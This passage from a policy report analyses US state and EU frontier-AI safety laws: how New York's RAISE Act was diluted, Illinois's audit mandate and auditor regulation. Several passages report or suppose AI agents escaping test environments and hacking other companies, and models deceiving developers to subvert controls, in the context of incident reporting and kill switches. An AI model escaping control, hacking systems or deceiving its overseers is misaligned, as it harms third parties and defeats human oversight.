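The negotiating record would explain much about why SB 53 lost its audit requirement. Drafts showing that TechNet or a developer asked for the removal of audits, and that the governor's office made it a condition of signing, would confirm dilution. A memo in which experts argued that no competent auditors would exist by 2030 would support the evidence-based explanation, though legislators could have addressed that concern by postponing the date again. Two months after the vote, Wiener said he could not recall key details of the late changes, the San Francisco Public Press reported, so the record may have to come from someone else.

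Comparing each developer's safety plan and model reports from before and after January 2026 would help to measure the law's effect, though not the motives behind it. The most useful comparisons would be for the companies that had disclosed least. If none of them changed anything, the law did little more than make existing practices legally binding.

Legislators' response to new evidence could also show which reading was right. If they narrowed the law because they knew too little, they should strengthen it as they learn more, and they did return to the subject of auditors in 2026. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Department of Technology must advise on whether to change the law's scope. But the September amendments also restricted what the state will learn, because a developer whose model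 weights were stolen would not have to report the theft if it knew of nobody who had been hurt.

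## New York: the RAISE Act and its amendment after passage

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Two Democrats from New York City, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored it. The bill would have banned the release of dangerous models, as California's SB 1047 would have, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to replace nearly all of it in the new year, largely with wording from SB 53. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

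### Bargaining after the vote

A New York governor can change a bill after both houses have passed it. She sends legislators a "redline", a copy marked with the changes she wants, and they know she may veto the bill if they refuse. If they agree, she signs the bill as passed, and they enact the changes the next year in a second bill, called a chapter amendment. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that Governor Hochul has actively used this process. David Dayen, the editor of The American Prospect, calls it a form of line-item veto.

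The Senate passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously on 12 June, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Hochul called the bill up on 8 December, sent her redline on 9 December, and signed the bill on 19 December, the last day she had to decide. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

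The serious bargaining took place in ten days between the governor's staff, the two sponsors and the legislative leaders, with no hearing and no vote. New Yorkers learned of the governor's redline only because people who had read it described it to reporters. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, citing such sources, that she had crossed out the entire bill and inserted a near copy of SB 53. Culpepper's theory predicts that business will do well in such settings.

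The procedure also lets a bill's opponents ask the governor to remove particular duties, which is more useful to them than a veto. Newsom could only sign or reject SB 1047, but Hochul could remove duties that companies disliked and still sign an AI safety law.

Hochul also had reasons to settle. Legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law, and City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) cited sources who said a veto looked likely if the rewrite was her final offer. That would have meant vetoing an AI safety bill shortly before an election year. In one poll, 84 per cent of New Yorkers supported the bill, though people can support a bill in a poll without following the issue.

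Once Hochul had signed, legislators could have kept the stricter law by never passing the amendment. They passed it as agreed, probably because they need her signature on other bills. The signed text was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law, but Hochul signed the amendment, which postponed that date, on 27 March. Read literally, the original law's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was therefore in force for eight days.

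### The bill in three versions

The first column below follows the bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the second follows the Senate's final print from June. Hochul signed the original bill (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*), so the June and December versions are the same. The last column follows the chapter amendment, the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

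| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for models above 10^26 operations | The same, counting only final training runs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models that copy a larger model's abilities | Covered | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | No special rule |
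| Release despite unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Loss of control | Not a covered harm | Only something to test for | A covered risk |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, advisers and officers | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if someone faces imminent death or serious injury |
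| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | The same | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Maximum penalty, first and repeat | 5% and 15% of total computing cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Attorney General and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

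Between March and June, the legislature made the first cuts to the bill, removing the annual audit, the whistleblower section and a duty to publish a safety plan before training began. It also made developers responsible for fewer of the harms that other people cause with their models. The March version covered a harm if the developer had made it substantially easier or more likely. By June, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the harm had to be foreseeable and one the developer could reasonably have prevented.

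The change to penalties mattered most for the largest companies. The fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million equal 5 and 15 per cent of $200 million, so the change lowered the maximum penalties for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on training. For one that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million.

It is unclear who asked for these early cuts. PolicyRisk's bill history lists amendments on 3 and 9 June but gives no reasons for them. Bores said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that he had shown two drafts to the leading AI companies and that some had commented in detail. But he shared those drafts before he introduced the bill, so the companies' comments do not explain what legislators removed in June.

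Most of the later changes came from Hochul's redline. It removed the release ban and replaced the computing-cost threshold with a revenue threshold. The revenue threshold excluded companies that train powerful models but earn little, such as Safe Superintelligence, which was thought to be doing large training runs without revenue. The redline also dropped the clause on knowledge distillation, the use of a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. According to Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the sponsors had included the clause to reach companies like China's DeepSeek.

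Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic report on each new model and report incidents. But the amended law penalizes only large developers for breaking these duties, so the duties are close to voluntary for smaller ones.

The amended law also drops two powers that the June text gave the Attorney General. She could have demanded to see a developer's safety plan, with redactions only where federal law required them, and could have asked a court for an injunction.

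### Where California's wording was stricter

Copying California strengthened the law in some places. The June text covered catastrophes caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or by serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The amendment added a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. Large developers must now send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The Attorney General can now also fine them for breaking their own frameworks.

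The new definition expands the law's coverage of loss of control less than it appears to, because the amendment also narrowed the list of incidents that developers must report. For example, a model might escape from a test environment and break into another company's computers without hurting anyone. Under the June text, the developer would have had to report this if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, since the model had acted without a user's request. Under the amended law, the developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

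The deception category might still apply. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the only reportable incident that does not require anyone to have suffered harm. A model that used unsecured access without deceiving its developer would not meet the definition.

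### Who asked for what

NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, wanted Hochul to veto the bill. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, wanted her to adopt California's law. Its president, Julie Samuels, told City & State that matching laws in the two states would create a national standard. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist, had opposed the bill for months. He and Tech:NYC both held fundraisers for Hochul shortly before the redline.

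The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, paid for the most visible campaign. Transformer found that the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for New York in 2025 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills. Its Google advertisements on the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times. Some warned of lost technology jobs and harm to start-ups, although the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. *RTFB the RAISE Act* answered a similar claim by saying that none of the 9,000 start-ups in question would have to do anything.

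As with SB 1047, investors were among the loudest opponents. Bores said that some Californian venture capital groups had declined to comment on his drafts and then paid to defeat the bill. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attacked the bill in an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. The group complained that the act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (Finger Lakes Public Radio, 2025), and its spokesman said it wanted a consistent national framework.

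The opponents' campaign cost little compared with what was at stake. Transformer put the American Innovators Network's spending at $300,000 or more, a minimum that is less than a third of the maximum fine for one first violation under the weakened law. The sponsors said that opponents together had spent millions. Supporters also raised money, and a fundraiser held by Bores brought Hochul's campaign $250,000. Labour groups and Geoffrey Hinton backed the bill too. Dayen reported suspicions that Hochul had left the bill on her desk for months to collect donations from both sides. Her spokeswoman said that donations had no effect on her decisions, and no public evidence shows otherwise.

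Hochul also went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry lobby, had asked. Lapowsky's sources said that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, and that Hochul ignored those preferences in her redline. If she had just been following the industry's demands, she would have kept that language. She may have wanted both states to have the same text, or copying a law that Newsom had already defended may have been the safest choice.

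### What the sponsors won back

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the final days as a negotiation from Hochul's text, with the sponsors trying to add things to it. They obtained:

- the 72-hour reporting deadline, where the redline had California's 15 days;
- a duty to report when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, without waiting to confirm it;
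- safety frameworks that describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk, where the redline asked only about its approach;
- a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations, up from $1 million;
- a dedicated office, paid for by the developers, with power to make rules.

That last power could matter more than the others. The office may require additional reports or publications that serve safety and transparency, including information gathered after an incident and copies of safety frameworks. Regulators could use this power to recover some of the disclosure requirements that the sponsors lost. Restoring the release ban would be harder, because the power concerns information.

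The law also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. California has no such requirement. New York's penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed.

Gounardes called the amended law the strongest in the country, and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was not the ceiling. Both claims are fair as comparisons with California, but the sponsors had lost a great deal of the bill they passed in June.

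### Dilution and harmonisation

Hochul gave two reasons for her changes. In her signing memorandum, she wrote that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to her press release, building on California's framework created a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states (reposted in EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*).

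The complaint about specificity is partly persuasive when applied to the release ban. The Reason Foundation objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the Attorney General would have extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. A company preparing a release would have had little guidance on how she would decide. But many laws rely on a standard of reasonableness, and legislators could have told the new office to define this one. Hochul's redline removed the ban instead.

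Harmonisation with California explains the amended Act's document requirements well. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can prepare one set for both. Preparing a single set costs less and does not reduce safety.

Harmonisation with California does not explain the lower fines. A maximum penalty creates no paperwork for a company that obeys the law, so New York's did not need to match California's. The release ban did not conflict with SB 53 either, since a developer could have obeyed both laws by holding back a dangerous model. There is a stronger case for harmonising reporting deadlines, because having two different deadlines is a nuisance during an emergency, but Hochul gave way on that point and the states still differ. The changes to fines,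 the release ban and reportable incidents are therefore better described as dilution.

Lapowsky argued that a copy of SB 53 would be largely redundant because the same companies already had to comply in California, and one of her sources saw little difference between signing the redline and vetoing the bill. That was too pessimistic even about the redline, because a second attorney general could bring a case if the first was slow or friendly with the industry. The final law goes beyond the text that Tech:NYC had asked Hochul to copy by adding faster reporting and a regulator with its own income. The result is close to the compromise that Peltzman's model predicts.

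### Building the office

Hochul has named the new body the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September 2026, nine months after she signed the RAISE Act, she announced the office's first full-time employee. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, identifies him as Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. He is the deputy director in charge of carrying out the act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that Department of Financial Services staff were already working on it and that more full-time employees would join in the following weeks and months.

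The law sets no budget for DIGIT. The department divides the office's costs among the large developers, so it does not have to negotiate funding with the legislature each year. The thresholds match those in California's law, under which five companies appeared to qualify, so each company would pay a noticeable share of a small total.

The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that a spokesperson would not say how the state would act against companies that failed to register. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the department has told developers to file summaries of internal risks within 30 days of the end of each quarter. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit. Her office had already publicised a portal where technology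 workers can report dangers, although the act does not protect them from retaliation.

By then Hochul was also asking for more than she had accepted in December. Several developers' AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and AI executives had called for a slowdown. At the September announcement, she said New York could look into requiring a "kill switch" to shut a model down, and that she would explore ways to build on the RAISE Act. California had dropped a similar requirement along with SB 1047. Hochul's change of tone fits Culpepper's account, since far more people were paying attention to AI safety than when she sent her redline.

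In November she launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a public university, to test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital, and more than 80 scientists will contribute. The centre restores part of what New York lost when legislators removed the annual audit. But it can study only what the companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out, whereas the auditor in the March 2025 bill had a right to see unredacted documents.

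## Illinois and California: mandatory audits and rules for auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Legislators in California and New York had each put an annual audit requirement in a bill in 2025 but removed it before the final vote. California enacted two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

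### Why audits are hard to enact

A developer that only has to disclose writes its own safety framework, decides how specific to be, and redacts its trade secrets before publishing it. An auditor asks for the unredacted version and the records behind it, and may find that a team skipped a test the developer had promised to run. The developer has to pay the auditor, give up staff time, and show an outsider material it would never publish. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

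An audit also makes a penalty more likely. If *q* is the chance that the state learns of a violation and *P* is the penalty, a developer that breaks the rules can expect to pay:

*q* × *P*

Suppose, for illustration, that the Attorney General would learn of one violation in twenty without audits and one in two with them. With Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, audits would raise the expected penalty from $50,000 to $500,000. That is still only 0.1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company with audit duties, so fines are probably not developers' main worry. A published finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more, because customers, reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers can read it.

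### What Illinois requires

SB 315 has the same compute and revenue thresholds as the laws in California and New York, so it covers the same companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that SB 315's definitions and structure closely follow those of both laws. Developers must publish frameworks and model reports, as in California, and report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York.

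From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, it must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, model reports, summaries of internal risks and truthful statements;
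- any material deviation, the reason for it and how the developer could do better;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority;
- the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls this a relatively modest audit because it checks whether a company followed its own framework, not whether the model is safe. A developer with poor safeguards could pass by following the poor plan it had published. The center also warns that an auditor cannot check compliance with a promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input". The audit could even encourage vagueness, since a company that promises specific tests gives its auditor more to find fault with. The auditor does not have to check whether the company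 reported incidents, because that duty is in a different part of the act.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy too, so the auditor may know more than they do.

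Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but it does not license them. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and is not required to change auditors after a few years.

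Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation. A large developer that skips its audit, breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

### The rival bills and the vote

SB 315 followed an earlier bill, SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced in February 2026 to limit developers' liability for catastrophes. SB 3444 covered death or serious injury to 100 or more people and property damage above $1 billion, including harm from biological or nuclear weapons that a model had helped someone build. A developer would have avoided liability if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill had no way to enforce the plan.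 Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told her that intent and recklessness are unusual tests for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, where fault typically does not matter.

OpenAI backed SB 3444, and a spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that by late May, OpenAI's Chris Lehane was calling the company's blanket support an oversight and saying that it had never supported the liability shield. That is hard to accept at face value because the shield was the bill's central provision, as PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* shows, and the rest was little more than a safety plan that nobody could enforce.

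Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported SB 3261, which combined catastrophic-risk duties with child protection and made developers liable for certain harms to children. It also supported a similar House bill, Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705 (the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*), which already included third-party audits of large developers.

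Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also a Democrat, had sponsored a Senate version of Didech's bill before she turned to SB 315. Moore (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that she switched because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in private talks. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both hired lobbyists in Springfield, took part in those talks. SB 315 omitted the child-protection duties but included an audit requirement. Both companies testified for the bill, and Cunningham later co-sponsored it.

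News reports on the bill's passage don't give separate positions for Google, Meta or xAI. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed the bill along with NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress. These groups argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. TechNet said that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations". This objection would be strong if auditors had to judge whether a model is safe, but it is weaker if they compare what a company did with what it promised. Judging whether a company has "substantially" complied still leaves some room for opinion.

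Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, the lobbying group that had campaigned against the RAISE Act, told senators that audits would burden start-ups with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts those start-ups, but Kudon answered that the figure would look small as AI companies grew, which is a fair point about the future. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, also quotes Senate Republican leader John Curran complaining that nothing in the first draft would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor.

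Edly-Allen amended the bill in response to requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the emergency management agency and the Secure AI Project, the advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 53. She specified auditors' qualifications, what their reports must contain and how confidential material would be protected. She also postponed the framework and audit duties from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the act. Didech, who took the bill through the House, said legislators had looked into whether anyone could do the audits. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026), they found enough small specialist firms and large accounting firms to keep the audit requirement.

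LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that Edly-Allen filed the new text on 11 May as an amendment to a bill that had been idle since April 2025. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 ten days later, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May. Curran became a co-sponsor.

### California regulates the auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, while SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for auditors that want to call themselves independent verification organisations. Neither law requires a developer to get an audit. The details below come from a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

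| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Anyone selling or conducting audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law | Auditors that apply for the credential |
| Compulsory for auditors? | Yes, from 1 January 2029 | No |
| What they must provide | Contact details, qualifications, services and the standards they follow | Evidence of expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them |
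| Continuing duties | Keep audit records for ten years and report changes within 90 days | Report yearly on methods, governance and funding |
| Help with liability | None | A court may take the audit into account |

AB 1405's conflict-of-interest rules are more detailed than Illinois's. An auditor may not take on an audit if any financial, business, employment or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the matters under audit. California's Government Operations Agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

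Some companies will need auditors anyway, because SB 1119, which Newsom signed the next day, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to a second summary on Mondaq. The summary also lists Connecticut and Virginia as earlier adopters of state-recognised AI verification, so the main new feature in California is the compulsory register.

Under SB 813, if someone sues a developer for harm caused by its model, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit should therefore help the developer argue that it was careful, while a bad one could help the plaintiff. A developer that never had an audit may have to explain why.

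On 18 September Newsom issued executive order N-9-26, which brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. The first summary gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the register. Registration still does not become compulsory for auditors until 2029.

The order also told the agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November 2026 on four more ambitious ideas:

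- placing verification organisations inside frontier developers' offices;
- having them check developers' frameworks, model reports and risk assessments;
- a "kill switch" that the government has verified;
- wider incident reporting that covers loss of control.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, also included audit and shutdown requirements. The order only calls for advice on these ideas, but it brings them back under consideration.

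### Private verifiers and their clients

SB 813 resembles a proposal by Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at the non-profit Fathom. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggested that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to take part and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

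Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Competing bodies could try different standards and methods at different prices, and the government could oversee them without knowing the right answer beforehand. He also wants them to examine companies instead of individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly and today's compute threshold will soon cover much less advanced firms. A verifier could pass safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

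This addresses part of the problem Callander raised, that regulators must act before they know which rule is right. But developers would choose among the competing bodies, and the least demanding body may win the most clients. Ball acknowledges this danger of a "race to the bottom" and proposes safeguards against it. Full protection from lawsuits would make the danger worse, because a certificate from a lenient body would protect a developer just as much as a certificate from a strict one. SB 813 gives developers less protection, but it lets a court consider the quality of the audit.

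Pollution auditing provides unusually good evidence about auditors whose clients pay them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own environmental auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much each change mattered.

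Financial auditors face the same temptation, even though they work under many more professional rules. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that concealed large debts. The scandal destroyed Andersen, so auditors do risk their reputations, but by then Enron's shareholders had already lost their money. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms, but it left companies paying for their own audits.

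Illinois has banned audit fees that depend on the result, which removes the crudest form of pressure. It has no inspection board and does not expressly stop an auditor from selling other services to the developer. The market is also tiny. If about five companies need audits, a specialist firm that loses one client loses a fifth of its possible customers. Illinois could copy the Gujarat reform fairly easily, because it already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. It could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

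### Why Illinois kept its audit

One explanation is that developers wanted the same rules everywhere. OpenAI said that the three states were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach", and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company calls this strategy "reverse federalism". The strategy explains why OpenAI supported SB 315, but not why the bill included an audit requirement, the main difference from the other two states' laws. Kudon complained about this difference, saying that the three states were meant to follow the same framework. OpenAI probably accepted the audit to get a third state law close to the one it wanted. It may also have wanted to repair its reputation, since it endorsed SB 315 less than a month after the criticism of SB 3444.

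The prospect of reduced liability is an even weaker explanation in Illinois, where the bill that offered it failed and SB 315 leaves every duty and remedy under other laws in place. It is a more plausible motive for developers to accept California's SB 813, but the benefit is small and the audits are voluntary.

Another possibility is that auditors lobbied for work. Developers' spending on audits would go to a few firms, so the benefits of an audit duty are concentrated as well as its costs. In Wilson's scheme, that would move the issue from entrepreneurial politics towards interest-group politics, with organised groups on both sides. Suppose, again as an invented example, that five developers each paid $2 million a year. The resulting $10 million market could transform a small specialist firm but would be a tiny share of a global accounting firm's revenue. The specialist firms would therefore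 have the most to gain but little money for lobbying. The global firms, which could afford to lobby, would have less reason to do so unless they expected legislators to extend audits to thousands of other companies.

There is little evidence that auditors were an effective lobby in 2026, though they may become one once they have clients to protect. Capitol News Illinois's reporters named developers, trade groups and non-profits in their accounts of SB 315, but no audit firm. Didech mentioned audit firms only as evidence that someone could do the work. California's laws contain more signs of the profession's interests. Licensed accountants automatically satisfy some of AB 1405's independence and reporting rules, and SB 813 requires the agency to let companies reuse audits they have already paid for under existing standards. Accountants might well have asked for both provisions, but legislators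 could also have added them just to avoid duplication.

California's SB 53 is a more helpful comparison. Anthropic supported both SB 53 and the Illinois bill, and the trade associations opposed both. The audit California dropped was also limited to checking a company against its own plan, and it would have started two years later than the Illinois audit, so leniency toward developers does not explain why the Illinois audit survived. The clearest changes were that OpenAI now supported a bill with an audit and that, on the day the House passed the bill, Pritzker promised to sign it. The subject had also become more alarming. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project testified that three leading developers had reported that their models could provide meaningful help in building a biological weapon. One case in each state is too few to show which of these changes was decisive.

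The Illinois audit is a partial exception to the theory. It costs the companies something, and their trade associations fought it and lost, but two of the covered companies supported it. CSIS notes that Michigan's HB 4668 would also require audits but is not close to passing, so Illinois is the only state with such a requirement for now. The audit duty does not begin until 2028, which gives opponents all of 2027 to seek an amendment. New York's legislators replaced most of the RAISE Act only three months after Hochul signed it.

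## The European Union: duties for general-purpose models from drafting to supervision

The European Union imposed duties on frontier developers before any American state did, and it can fine a company far more for breaking them. Its AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, but one chapter covers the developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. That chapter has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

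Three of the largest member states tried to keep binding duties for general-purpose models out of the Act, and developers then lobbied for months over the details. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, which apply to many firms, but kept to its timetable for the few frontier developers, the opposite of what Olson's theory would suggest.

### How the duties got into the Act

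The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, with no duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023. That autumn Spain, which was chairing the member states' side of the negotiations, suggested stricter requirements for more powerful models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the talks progressed until November, when Germany, France and Italy rejected comprehensive regulation under pressure from their domestic AI companies.

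In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy proposed ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, citing Reuters, explains that companies could choose whether to sign a code of conduct, which would bind those that signed, with no penalties at first. Developers would have published data sheets on their models, with the intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. The law itself would have covered AI systems and their uses, leaving the underlying models to the code.

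The main companies behind this reversal were Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring, and Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. Aleph Alpha had just announced a funding round of about $500 million, backed by German companies such as Bosch and SAP. Neither start-up could outspend Google or Microsoft, but each was its country's best hope of competing with them, and a government will do more for such a company than for an American one. Under EU voting rules, four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population between them, so they needed only one more government to form a blocking minority.

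The Commission answered with a compromise that, by Taylor Wessing's account, kept the tiers but weakened the regulation overall. AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models would make the Act a historic failure. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Those whose models pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, must also:

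- evaluate the model;
- assess and reduce the risks it poses;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

The three governments lost their main demand, because these duties bind every company and carry fines. But they won substantial concessions. The Commission could not impose a fine until August 2026, and developers that release smaller models openly, as Mistral did, are exempt from some of the documentation. When negotiators chose the compute threshold, the Commission thought it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, which left out both European start-ups. This is roughly the result Peltzman's model predicts, except that the heaviest duties fell on the companies that no government represented in the negotiations. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the European Parliament publicly questioned whose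 interests Mistral had been defending.

### Writing the code of practice

The Act sets out its four duties for the most powerful models in only a few lines, without specifying how thoroughly a developer must test a model or who should do the testing. CSIS reports that legislators left those questions to a code of practice because the technology was so new. Callander's argument supports this choice, since a code is easier to revise than a statute as regulators learn. Using a code also moved the decisions that would cost developers money into a process that few voters would hear of.

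The AI Office opened that process in September 2024 with about a thousand participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. Independent experts, most of them academics, chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties began to apply.

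Developers had better access to the chairs than anyone else. The AI Office invited them to separate workshops on each draft, while other participants mostly sent written comments and asked questions in large online meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained about this in April 2025. But the chairs needed to hear from the few people who had tested a frontier model, which is the dependence on industry expertise that Culpepper describes.

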